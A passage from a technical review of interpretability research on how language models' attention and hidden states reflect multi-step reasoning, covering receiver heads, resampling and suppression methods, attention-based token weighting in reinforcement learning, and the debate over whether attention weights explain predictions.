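In Qwen3-14B, all three predictions were best around layer 25 of 40. They were much worse when the model saw a sentence without the facts and rules, worse again when the probe received only word counts, and close to chance with shuffled labels. These baselines rule out more than a random-model baseline does, because they show that word choice alone can't explain the result, but they don't test whether the model detects that a sentence repeats a given fact. Facts appear word for word in the puzzle, unlike derived conclusions,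 so repetition could reveal part of the depth.

The three predictions are also less independent than they seem. In the test set, 90% of node pairs one level apart had a direct link, compared with about 11% at two levels and 8% at five. Given only the correct depths, linking every pair one level apart would recover the links with an F1 of 0.86, so recovering the graph mostly requires getting the depths right.

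Zhong and colleagues also changed the hidden states of Qwen3-4B during reasoning so that their probes would read the correct graph. On 121 puzzles that the model had got wrong, with three attempts each, correct answers rose from 47 to 63 of 363 after one change and to 73 after three. On puzzles it had got right, the number stayed close to 332 of 363. This suggests that the structure affects the model's answers, but they compared the changes only with leaving the hidden states alone. The correct graph also contains information about the solution, so the changes may have given the model some of that information.

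Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a simpler task in *H-Probes*. A model receives a small binary tree with shuffled labels and writes the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes through a third. The probes take the vectors at the nodes of the written path, compress them to 10 dimensions and predict each node's depth and the distance between nodes.

| | Hou and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Dawes and colleagues |
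|---|---|---|---|
| Probe input | Attention to each statement | Average vector of each sentence | Vector of each node in the answer |
| Main tasks | Number sorting, logic puzzles, science questions | Logic puzzles, maths problems | Paths through small trees |
| Prediction | Usefulness and height | Depth, distance and links | Depth and distance |
| Probe type | Nearest neighbours | Linear | Linear |
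| Baselines | Random model | Sentence alone, word counts, shuffled labels | Shuffled nodes |

The distance probe worked best on the models that could do the task. DeepSeek-R1's 14-billion-parameter distilled model found the exact path 88.5% of the time, and the probe's typical error was about 0.6 steps. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, with 22.7% accuracy, the error was about 1.1 steps. The depth probe was weaker, with a correlation of 0.37 between predicted and true depth in the 14-billion-parameter model. Dawes and colleagues chose the best layer for each model without testing that choice on separate data, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

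The distance results also have a simple alternative explanation, which is that the probe reads the nodes' positions in the written answer. In half of the examples the answer is a single shortest path in a tree, so the number of steps between two nodes equals the number of places between them. This would also explain why the probe did better on correct answers, because in an incorrect path the places no longer match the distances. Shuffling the nodes does not test for this. Paths with a third node are a better test because they can double back. Dawes and colleagues show examples of such paths in which the model's vectors for repeated visits to a node lie close together, but they picked those examples for their quality.

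On school maths problems, where another language model worked out which reasoning steps depended on which, the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model gave correlations of 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. Removing the directions found by the distance probe lowered the model's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 2.7 for random directions. In a chat model of the same size, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points. Before the removal, the chat model solved only 76% of the problems, compared with 91% for the reasoning model, and it wrote shorter solutions in which each step depended mainly on the one before. Dawes and colleagues therefore attribute its larger drop to a more fragile computation rather than a clearer internal tree.

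## Sentence-to-sentence attention in written reasoning

Scoring a probe for reasoning trees requires knowing which steps depend on which. Puzzle datasets include these dependencies, but the long solutions that reasoning models write do not, so Dawes and colleagues had to use another language model to identify them in the solutions they studied. Attention between the parts of a solution might reveal the dependencies without labels.

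The last-token view doesn't show how a step in the middle of a solution drew on earlier ones, and keeping the rows of all tokens is impractical. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied solutions by DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers of 40 heads. The solutions averaged 4,208 tokens, or 144 sentences. At that length the model produces about 34 billion attention weights, which take up 68 gigabytes at two bytes each. Treating every sentence as one unit makes the problem manageable:

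| What remains | Size | 1,920 heads, 4,208 tokens, 144 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | heads × tokens² | 34 billion |
| One sentence matrix per head | heads × sentences² | 40 million |
| One score per sentence and head | heads × sentences | 276,480 |
| One score per sentence, from a few selected heads | sentences | 144 |

### Iteration heads in a small model

In a small enough model, the links between written steps are visible in the raw attention patterns. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on tasks that update a running state once per input. In the parity task, the inputs are 0s and 1s, and the state flips whenever the next input is 1. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the model writes the states 1, 1, 0, 1, where the final 1 means that the number of 1s in the input is odd.

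The model predicts the third state from the position of the second. In layer 1, the head attends to the end-of-input marker and retrieves its position. The feed-forward network compares this with the current position to determine which input comes next. In layer 2, the head attends to that input, here the third, and the last feed-forward network combines it with the second state, which is already at the current position. Cabannes and colleagues call this circuit an iteration head. It appears as a vertical line in the first attention matrix and a diagonal line in the second.

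Trained models developed both lines, which hardly changed with the input values. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers set all other attention weights to zero, but fell nearly to chance when they removed either head's focus instead. The attention patterns therefore show steps that the model uses, though not the value of the state at each step.

Other circuits can solve the same tasks. In some models with small vectors, the second head attended only to every other input. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that the first head had already copied each input to its neighbour, which would be another relay. Models trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on a harder-looking task with 11 possible states reused the circuit when switched to parity. They solved parity in under 300 epochs in total, compared with about 1,000 for models trained from scratch.

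*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) compared small models that learned to count with and without written reasoning. The models that reasoned in writing developed deeper-layer attention heads that retrieved specific items, while the others developed shallow-layer heads that attended broadly.

### From token pairs to receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues' model has too many heads and tokens to inspect in this way. They chose ten competition-style maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, for a total of 20 traces. They dropped the sentences that came after the model had settled on an answer.

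Their reduction starts by averaging each head's attention over all pairs of tokens in two sentences. If u is the later sentence and v the earlier one,

$$E^{(l,h)}_{uv}=\frac{1}{|u|\,|v|}\sum_{m\in u}\sum_{n\in v}A^{(l,h)}_{mn}$$

Next, they average each column of this matrix to find how much attention a sentence receives from later ones. They skip near neighbours, because they want to find distant connections. For a trace of S sentences, the score of sentence v is

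$$r_v=\frac{1}{S-v-3}\sum_{u=v+4}^{S}E_{uv}$$

This follows the main text, which includes only pairs at least four sentences apart. The rule in an appendix ignores the nearest four sentences, which would start the sum one sentence later.

Finally, they measure how unevenly a head distributes its attention over sentences by the kurtosis of its scores. For n scored sentences with mean score $\bar r$,

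$$\kappa=\frac{\frac1n\sum_v (r_v-\bar r)^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_v (r_v-\bar r)^2\right)^2}$$

Kurtosis depends on the fourth power of each score's distance from the mean, so a few extreme scores raise it sharply. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. With 20 sentences, the kurtosis is 18.05 if one sentence gets all the attention, 8.11 if two share it equally, and 1 if ten do. Bogdan and colleagues average each head's kurtosis over the traces and call the heads with the highest values receiver heads.

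Kurtosis does not depend on the scale of the distribution, so a head that gives 0.99 of its attention to the start token can still rank as a receiver head if the remaining 0.01 falls on one sentence. The maximum kurtosis also increases with the number of sentences, from 18 for 20 sentences to 138 for 140, which means long traces can dominate a head's average.

A head's status as a receiver head is fairly stable across problems. Kurtosis computed on half of the problems correlated at r = .67 with kurtosis on the other half, although each half contained only five problems. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average pairwise correlation of .60. The correlation was .45 for randomly selected heads, so much of the agreement is not specific to receiver heads and could come from something that affects most heads, such as a sentence's position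 or length.

### Which sentences draw attention

Bogdan and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into eight types. Sentences that state a plan, express uncertainty or check earlier work received the most attention from receiver heads. Calculations, the most common type at 33% of sentences, received very little. The ranking was similar in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though the differences were smaller. For that model they averaged 64 heads instead of 16, because this made the differences more pronounced.

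Part of this result may follow from how they compute the scores. One trace works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Sentences 29 to 32 add up five terms, and each starts from the total in the sentence before:

- 393216 + 24576 = 417,792
- 417,792 + 1536 = 419,328
- 419,328 + 96 = 419,424
- 419,424 + 6 = 419,430

The score leaves out the next three sentences, so it doesn't count the use of the first three totals. An iteration head would pose the same problem. In the parity task, each input is needed once, while every later position attends to the end marker, so the marker would get the highest score and the steps would look unimportant. A sentence with a low score may therefore still have been necessary.

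Sentence length could also affect the ranking. When attention falls on a single word, as it does with statements, averaging over tokens gives shorter sentences higher scores. Many of the uncertain and planning sentences in the transcript are short, such as "Let me check that." Summing over the earlier sentence's tokens instead would show whether the ranking depends on the averaging.

### Checking importance by resampling

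A separate method measures a sentence's importance without looking inside the model. Bogdan and colleagues stopped a trace just before the sentence, had the model continue 100 times, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the model answers 19 in 40% of continuations without the sentence and 80% with it, and answers 20 in the rest, the divergence is 0.38.

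Often the model simply writes an equivalent sentence in place of the one removed. The researchers therefore count only continuations whose replacement sentence $T_i$ differs in meaning from the original $S_i$, as judged by a separate model that compares sentences. If A′ is the answer after a replacement and A the answer with the original, the counterfactual importance is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

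Resampling ranked planning and uncertain sentences highest. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, ranked calculations highest. The rankings differ because a model that has decided on a calculation will usually carry it out, so resampling attributes the effect to the decision, while forcing an answer attributes it to the calculation.

In the base-16 problem, the model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading digit's four-bit form begins with a zero. In sentence 13, it proposes converting the number to decimal, and its chance of ending at the correct answer, 19, rises sharply after falling for several sentences. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the rise, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

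Replacements for calculations are often equivalent to the original, so filtering leaves few continuations, and the estimate is noisy when fewer than ten remain. A replaced idea can also come back later in the trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) measure how many interventions it takes to keep a sentence's content from returning. They also find that replacements sampled from the model have larger effects than handwritten ones, which the model tends to ignore or correct.

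The main practical argument for receiver heads is that attention scores need only one pass over the finished text, whereas resampling each of 144 sentences 100 times requires 14,400 continuations per trace. To test whether the two measures agree, Bogdan and colleagues computed how much each sentence changes the probability that each distant later sentence appears, and averaged the size of these changes. The rank correlation between this average and receiver-head scores averaged .22, with a 95% confidence interval from .17 to .30, and was positive in 18 of 20 traces.

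The relationship is consistent but weak, since a rank correlation of .22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. The measures also disagree about sentences that check earlier work, which are among the three most attended types but have lower counterfactual importance. *Thought Branches* claims that methods based on the model's behaviour and on its internals converge on the same sentences, but these figures don't justify so strong a claim. In a later version of *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues put resampling first and report that the links between sentences can help predict a problem's difficulty.

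### Suppressing attention to a sentence

Receiver heads show which sentences attract attention in general, but not which later sentence depends on which earlier one. To find these links, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured the change in the model's predictions at each later token as a KL divergence. They then averaged the logarithm of this divergence over the tokens of each later sentence. Because the text stays fixed, the method measures direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

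In the base-16 trace, the strongest links were between sentences that a reader would also connect. Sentence 12, which expresses doubt about the answer of 20 bits, is linked to sentence 43, which gives 19, and to sentence 66, which explains the error. Sentence 32, which completes the decimal conversion, is linked to sentences 46 and 59, where the model begins and finishes checking it. This is one example, and the links are easy to recognise from the text itself.

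Across the 20 traces, the suppression and resampling matrices had a mean rank correlation of .20 (.12 to .27), and .34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Suppression correlated at .19 with receiver-head scores. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlation with resampling substantial because the measures capture partly different effects and resampling is noisy. That is reasonable, but it means neither measure can strongly validate the other. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking a sentence puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

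In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared suppression scores with links between steps in the text, such as a premise leading to a result or a doubt about an earlier step. Human annotators labelled 31 traces and agreed closely on the links (Krippendorff's alpha of .92, where 1 is perfect agreement). Language models then labelled 1,260 more traces. On the reasoning model QwQ-32B, suppression scores predicted the links no better than choosing the nearest earlier steps.

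A model doesn't have to compute in the order its text suggests, so a mismatch with the annotations doesn't prove suppression wrong. The comparison with the nearest steps is stronger evidence against it, because it suggests that much of what the scores measure is how close together the sentences are. Closeness could also explain why suppression and resampling correlate more at short distances, if both measures decline as sentences get further apart.

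### Removing receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether the model needs its receiver heads. They ran it 16 times on each of 32 maths problems after ablating the 128, 256 or 512 heads with the highest kurtosis. As a control, they ablated the same number of other heads in each layer, because receiver heads are more common in late layers. Accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals, was:

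| Heads ablated | None | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads | 64.1 (56.0–72.1) | 48.8 (39.3–58.3) | 27.7 (17.2–38.2) |
| Matched other heads | 64.1 (56.0–72.1) | 52.7 (43.0–62.5) | 37.3 (27.5–47.1) |

Neither group differed significantly from the baseline with 128 heads ablated. The groups differed significantly from each other only with 512 heads ablated (p = .02). The gap was nearly the same among runs that produced an answer, 29% against 39%.

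This is modest evidence that high-kurtosis heads matter more than others. Ablating the matched heads lowered accuracy by 26.8 points, compared with 36.4 for the receiver heads. Correcting for the three head counts tested would raise the p-value to about .06. The 512 heads are more than a quarter of the model, whereas the sentence scores come from the top 16 to 64. Removing 128 heads made no clear difference. In some late layers, more than half of the heads were among the 512. The control heads there were the lowest-kurtosis heads, some of which were also in the receiver group, so they were not a random sample.

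The experiment also removes everything the heads do, including any attention to nearby text, so it can't show that the model performed worse because it lost access to planning sentences.

### Position in the trace

A sentence's score depends on its position in the trace. Attention weights sum to 1, so the attention available to a late sentence is split among more sentences, which lowers its score. Bogdan and colleagues call this dilution. But attention also tends to fall with distance, and late sentences are followed only by nearby ones, which raises their average score.

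Two invented heads that ignore content show how large these effects can be. In a trace of 120 sentences, one head spreads its attention evenly over the current sentence and all earlier ones. The other gives each sentence 5% less than the one after it. Using the scoring rule above, with each sentence as one unit, the scores are:

| | Sentence 20 | Sentence 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Even attention | 0.0169 | 0.0089 |
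| Attention that falls with distance | 0.0099 | 0.0280 |

The first head makes the early sentence look nearly twice as important, and the second makes the late one look almost three times as important. Skipping the nearest sentences reduces the proximity effect but does not remove it.

Sentence types are not evenly spread across a trace, so position could affect the comparison between them. Sentences that check earlier work mostly come in the second half, so proximity might explain why they get so much attention despite their lower counterfactual importance. Bogdan and colleagues say that exploratory analyses found no sign that position invalidates their findings, but they give no figures. A stronger test would compare each sentence only with sentences at a similar position in other traces.

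### Are the attended sentences secondary sinks?

A sentence may also draw attention because it contains a secondary sink. Wong and colleagues found such sinks in a DeepSeek model the same size as the one in *Thought Anchors*. A sink would raise a sentence's score in many heads, which could explain why the same sentences score highly across heads.

The comparison with base models is compatible with this. Bogdan and colleagues gave the same traces to the base version of Qwen-14B, which has no reasoning training. The most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention through the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. They suggested that reasoning training teaches a model to focus on particular sentences, but called this tenuous because R1-Distill-Llama-8B did not differ from its base model in this way. Secondary sinks similarly are common in Qwen models trained on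 maths but absent from several other model families.

Sinks probably aren't the whole explanation. The Llama model also has receiver heads. In the Qwen model, these heads become more common towards the last layers, whereas secondary sinks emerge in the middle layers and some fade after a few layers. Empty sinks also wouldn't explain the weak correlation with resampling. Suppressing attention to a sentence can't settle the question, because blocking a sink forces idle heads to attend elsewhere, which could change the model's predictions even if the sentence contained nothing useful. A direct test would be to remove the sink tokens from the sentence averages and check whether the same sentences still stand out.

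### Replications in other models

Other researchers have found receiver heads easily. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on protecting reasoning models from imitation, applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. It reports a median kurtosis of 7.5 and a 95th percentile of 23.2, so even a typical head concentrated its attention on a few sentences. The most attended sentences again tended to state plans or reflect on earlier steps. The paper repeats the earlier observation with a similar score, but does not test whether position or attention sinks cause it.

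Results are less consistent on where the heads are and which models have them. A small project on legal reasoning, *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, found receiver heads concentrated in the later layers of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a trend that Bogdan and colleagues had not seen in that model. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026), another informal study, compared a Qwen 3 reasoning model with the non-reasoning Gemma-3-4B-IT. The reasoning model's receiver heads were in later layers, but it did not have a larger share of them. The two models come from different developers, so the difference in layers may be unrelated to reasoning.

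### Looking back and drawing attention: WAAD and FAI

Sentence averages can't show which word in a sentence attracts attention or where in a sentence the model attends to earlier text. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead reduced the attention matrices to two numbers per token in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*. They computed how far back each head attends on average, then classed the 30% of heads with the shortest distances as local and the 30% with the longest as global.

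The windowed average attention distance (WAAD) measures how far back a token looks in the average matrix of the local heads, with distances capped at W = 10 tokens:

$$\text{WAAD}_t=\sum_{s\le t}\bar A^{\text{loc}}_{ts}\,\min(t-s,\,W)$$

WAAD measures how far back a token attends on average, weighting each distance by its attention and, in this example, capping distances at 10 tokens. A token that gives 0.30 of its attention to itself, 0.60 to the previous token and 0.10 to a token 40 places back has a WAAD of 0.60 × 1 + 0.10 × 10 = 1.6. If the weights were 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, the WAAD would be 5.3. In Qwen3-4B-Base, WAAD tends to peak where a new phrase begins and drop within the phrase. The model was also less certain about the next token at these peaks.

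Future attention influence (FAI) measures how much later tokens attend to a token in the average matrix of the global heads. If $\mathcal T(s)$ is the set of tokens 10 to 100 places after token s,

$$\text{FAI}_s=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T(s)|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T(s)}\bar A^{\text{glob}}_{ts}$$

On 70 maths questions, 53% of FAI peaks came at or just after a WAAD peak, compared with 37% when the positions were shuffled. Li and colleagues interpret this as a rhythm in which the model attends to earlier text to plan a step, then writes an anchor token that later tokens keep attending to.

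They also report that receiver heads and global heads pick out the same tokens, with FAI peaks coinciding 61% of the time, against 22% by chance. But FAI covers at most the next 100 tokens, which is between three and four sentences in the traces of *Thought Anchors*, and the receiver-head score excludes nearly all of that range. The agreement shows that the two groups of heads behave alike over short distances, but gives little evidence about whether FAI finds the sentences that receiver heads return to much later.

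Selecting heads by distance probably puts many idle heads in the global group, because a head that gives most of its attention to the start token has a long average attention distance. The fixed range is also cut short near the end of a response, where a token may have only 20 successors, all of them close. Li and colleagues observed more high-FAI tokens near the final answer and attributed this to the model consolidating its reasoning, but the shorter distances would have the same effect.

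To test whether high-FAI tokens influence the text that follows, they replaced a token with one of the model's other likely choices and let the model continue. They then measured the overlap in content words between the new and original continuations, dividing the number of words in both by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.534 after changes at high-FAI tokens and 0.631 after changes at low-FAI tokens, and it was lower for high-FAI tokens in 87% of trials. This supports FAI as a marker of influential positions, but it doesn't show that attention transmits the influence, because changing a word that begins a new phrase may redirect the text whether or not later tokens attend to it.

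Li and colleagues then used both measures in reinforcement learning, as Nie and colleagues did with their scores for reasoning steps. Ordinary training rewards or penalises all tokens of a response equally. They multiplied the reward or penalty by 1.5 for selected tokens, with attention taken from five layers in the middle third of the model. Selecting tokens by WAAD means choosing those where it changes most from one token to the next. In the combined version, an anchor token that mostly continues the phrase before it shares its extra weight with the token that introduced the phrase. Final accuracy, in per cent, was:

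| Tokens with extra weight | Countdown puzzle, 4B | Five maths tests, 4B | Five maths tests, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 37.1 | 39.4 |
| Random | 55.0 | 37.1 | 39.6 |
| Most uncertain | 57.7 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| Selected by WAAD | 59.9 | 38.6 | 41.3 |
| Selected by FAI | 60.4 | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| Combined | 63.1 | 39.2 | 43.2 |

The random and uncertainty controls make this better evidence than a comparison with ordinary training alone. Giving the extra weight to the lowest-ranked 40% of tokens in the combined version lowered the 8B model's average to 32.5%, which also suggests that the ranking is informative.

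The size of the benefit is doubtful, however. The 43.2% comes from giving extra weight to the top 40% of tokens. With 20%, 60% or 80%, the 8B model scored between 40.2% and 40.7%, little better than with uncertain tokens. The benefit falls from 3.8 points to about 1 on either side of the 40% setting, so much of it may be due to chance or to choosing the setting on the same tests that measure the result.

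## Whether the model uses what the summary shows

The experiments with FAI did not settle whether attention carries a token's influence to later text. Many studies of attention leave a similar gap because it is easy to confuse three claims about a pattern. The weakest is that a person or a probe can read the pattern from the weights. A stronger claim is that the pattern reflects information that moved from one position to another, and the strongest is that the model's answer depends on that information. In the six-token example, the matrix shows that head 1 gives S1 0.40 of its attention. But how much information moved also depends on the vectors at S1's tokens, and later layers determine whether the answer depends on that information.

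Hou and colleagues' probing scores support only the claim that the pattern is readable. They acknowledge that a model might encode a reasoning tree by accident without using it, so they also ran a causal test on GPT-2.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument started with models that had a single attention layer. A recurrent network read a text in both directions and produced a vector for each word, attention took a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer made the prediction. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reason for the prediction.

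Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held reliably in their experiments. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure averaged 0.37 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings). On questions that required combining two supporting facts, it was 0.17. When they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlations rose to about 0.65 and 0.84. They suggested that the recurrent network lowers the correlations because each word's vector already contains information about other words.

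For the second test, they kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but weights that attended to "was" instead gave effectively the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many examples in every dataset, though rarely for patients whom a model had identified as diabetic from hospital notes, where a few words largely determine the prediction.

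Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the argument from alternative weights. Their main objection is that a trained part of the model computes the attention weights, whereas Jain and Wallace set the alternative weights by hand for each example, and no model existed that would have produced them. They also argue that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false. A yes-or-no classifier reduces the weights for each film review, 179 on average, to one number, so many combinations of weights will give the same result.

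They then trained complete models to copy the original predictions while attending differently. This worked, although the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. To see whether the new weights were as informative, they gave them to a simple model that processes each word without its context. The F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Original model | Original model, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, original weights | Simple model, copy's weights |
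|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On every dataset except anaemia, the original weights were a much better guide than the copy's weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter, and a different model can use it. But the second and third columns show that attention contributed little on the film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two news datasets where attention also contributed little, because weights that a model hardly needs are a poor test of either view.

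The two sets of results are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction often doesn't depend on the particular weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights are informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe how the model reached its prediction. They advise caution about treating attention as the only faithful explanation. A reasoning tree recovered from attention is meant to be faithful, so Jain and Wallace's challenge applies to it.

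### What carries over to causal models

Some of the 2019 evidence applies less to multi-step reasoning. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) used the same kind of adversarial training and found alternative attention weights for classification tasks, but not for question answering or for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Alternative weights seem easiest to find when the output is a single yes or no. But failing to train a model with alternative weights doesn't prove that none exists.

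The problem of mixed vectors is worse in a causal model. After a few layers, the vector at each position combines information from many tokens, as the recurrent network's vectors did, but a causal model has many attention layers instead of one. Changing an attention weight in one layer also changes the attention in later layers.

More recent studies have tended to intervene on models instead of comparing heatmaps. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) attributes this shift partly to Serrano and Smith's 2019 finding that removing highly attended tokens often had little effect. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) examines the dispute in three causal models, GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2 and OPT. It first checks that an intervention has moved attention, here 16% to 24% of the total, and then tests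 whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without the first check, unchanged behaviour could simply mean that the intervention failed to move attention.

### A weight is not a contribution

An attention head adds up vectors, and the weight is only one factor in the size of each vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position i as

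$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn the vector at position j into a value vector, and $W^O$ maps that vector back to the size the model uses between layers. They propose measuring token j's contribution by the length of the vector it adds, $\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|$, instead of by $\alpha_{ij}$ alone.

Suppose a head gives token 1 a weight of 0.8 and token 2 a weight of 0.2, and their transformed vectors are (0.3, 0.4) and (4, 0). The vectors have lengths 0.5 and 4, so their weighted contributions have lengths 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Token 1 gets four times as much attention as token 2 but contributes half as much.

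In BERT, the difference was largest for the tokens that draw the most attention. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary words. The separator got large weights but contributed little, which supports the view that heads attend to it when their function doesn't apply. For ordinary words, the weights are a better guide to contribution, because vector lengths within a head typically varied by only about 22% around their average. But in one head in layer 2, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

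The norm-based measure is therefore another way to handle attention sinks. If the start token's transformed vector has length 0.1 and all the others have length 1, the contributions in head 1 of the six-token example are 0.05 for the start token, 0.40 for S1, 0.05 for S2 and 0.05 for the last token. The sink almost disappears without anyone identifying and deleting it. A sink that passes useful content to other tokens would keep its large contribution.

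The measure also allows better pooling. Contributions are vectors that the layer adds up, so a researcher can add them over all the heads, and over all the tokens of a statement, before measuring the length:

$$c^{(l)}_{iS}=\Big\|\sum_h\sum_{j\in S}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{ij}f^{(l,h)}(x_j)\Big\|$$

This sum distinguishes between two heads that take different information from the same token, whereas averaging their weights does not. Using it to compute a number for each statement would have given the tree probe a better input than averaged weights, though it would also have required saving the value vectors.

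A vector's length measures only how much content attention moved. Two long vectors in opposite directions can cancel, and a long vector has no effect on the answer if no later layer responds to its direction. When content passes through an intermediate token, the measure also attributes it to that token rather than to the statement it came from.

### Different weights with the same output

Sometimes part of an attention row has no effect on the head's output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that this happens whenever the number of tokens, n, is greater than the length of the value vectors, d. The matrix with one transformed vector per token has rank at most d, so the weights can change in at least n − d independent directions without changing the output, or n − d − 1 if they must still sum to 1.

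If a head's transformed vectors for three tokens are the single numbers 1, 0 and −1, the attention weights 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 give an output of 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. The weights 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05 also give 0.10. A probe could easily tell these two rows of weights apart, but the rest of the model receives the same number from the head in both cases, so the difference can't affect the answer through this head.

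Brunner and colleagues define effective attention as what is left of a row after removing the part that doesn't affect the output. It is the projection of the row onto the space spanned by the columns of T, and for both rows above it is 0.05, 0 and −0.05. Two rows with the same output have the same effective attention, but its entries need not be positive or sum to 1. In BERT, whose value vectors have length 64, effective and raw attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and increasingly different for longer ones. In the middle layers, the peak on the separator vanished in effective attention, which agrees with the norm-based result.

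Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, tried to restore the missing properties by also requiring each row to sum to 1. They call the result "efficient attention". Their proof that it is never negative fails, since with the same three values and weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, their projection gives 0.758, 0.333 and −0.092. They tested the method only on small classifiers like those in the 2019 dispute.

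The theorem does not apply to the number-sorting task, because the lists have 16 numbers and GPT-2's value vectors have length 64. It matters more for the language tasks. LLaMA-7B's value vectors have length 128, and a ProofWriter prompt with 24 statements and four worked examples is much longer than that. However, the model did not compute the alternative rows, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights set by hand applies to them too. The theorem means that researchers should check whether a probe still works on the part of the observed row that has an effect, but it doesn't make that row wrong.

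### Pruning heads in GPT-2

Hou and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned GPT-2 uses the heads behind its attention patterns by removing heads and measuring accuracy. They first sorted the heads by what they focus on. Let $p_r$ be the average attention that a head gives to the r-th smallest of the 16 numbers, over many test lists. The size entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{r=1}^{16}p_r\log_2 p_r$$

The entropy over ranks is 0 if the head always attends to a number of the same rank, 1 if it divides its attention equally between two ranks, and 4 if it attends equally to all ranks. Position entropy is the same quantity computed over positions in the list. Since the lists are in random order, a head that focuses on particular ranks can't also focus on particular positions.

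They removed heads in order of increasing entropy. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on size, about 14 of 144, caused a large drop in accuracy. Removing the 40% most focused on position, about 58 heads, hardly changed it. For k = 1, accuracy stayed high even after they removed 90% of the heads in this order. They conclude that their probing scores are causally related to the model's performance, and that the model reasons by following the tree.

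The experiment shows that the size-focused heads matter for the task, but not that the model follows the tree. Any method of finding the k-th smallest number in a randomly ordered list depends on the numbers' sizes, not their positions. A model could count how many numbers are smaller than each number and output the one with a count of k − 1. This model would not follow the tree, because it never selects the k smallest numbers as a group, but it would still fail without its size-focused heads.

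The low-entropy group may also include heads with no role in the tree, because a head that always attends to the largest number has a size entropy of 0. Removing a head also removes its other functions, as in the receiver-head ablation. Removing the size-focused heads should lower both the probing scores and the accuracy, but the two drops would then have a common cause, which doesn't show that one causes the other.

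A more specific test would use the order of the steps. If the model follows the tree, removing only the lower-layer heads that attend to the k smallest numbers should stop the upper layers from finding the answer among them. Removing only the upper-layer heads should leave the selection of the k smallest numbers intact.

Comparing size heads with position heads is also not a full control. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, compares its selected heads with random heads outside the selected groups, for every number of heads up to half the model's total. Such controls matter because removing many heads can hurt performance regardless of what those heads do, as removing the matched heads did in the receiver-head ablation.

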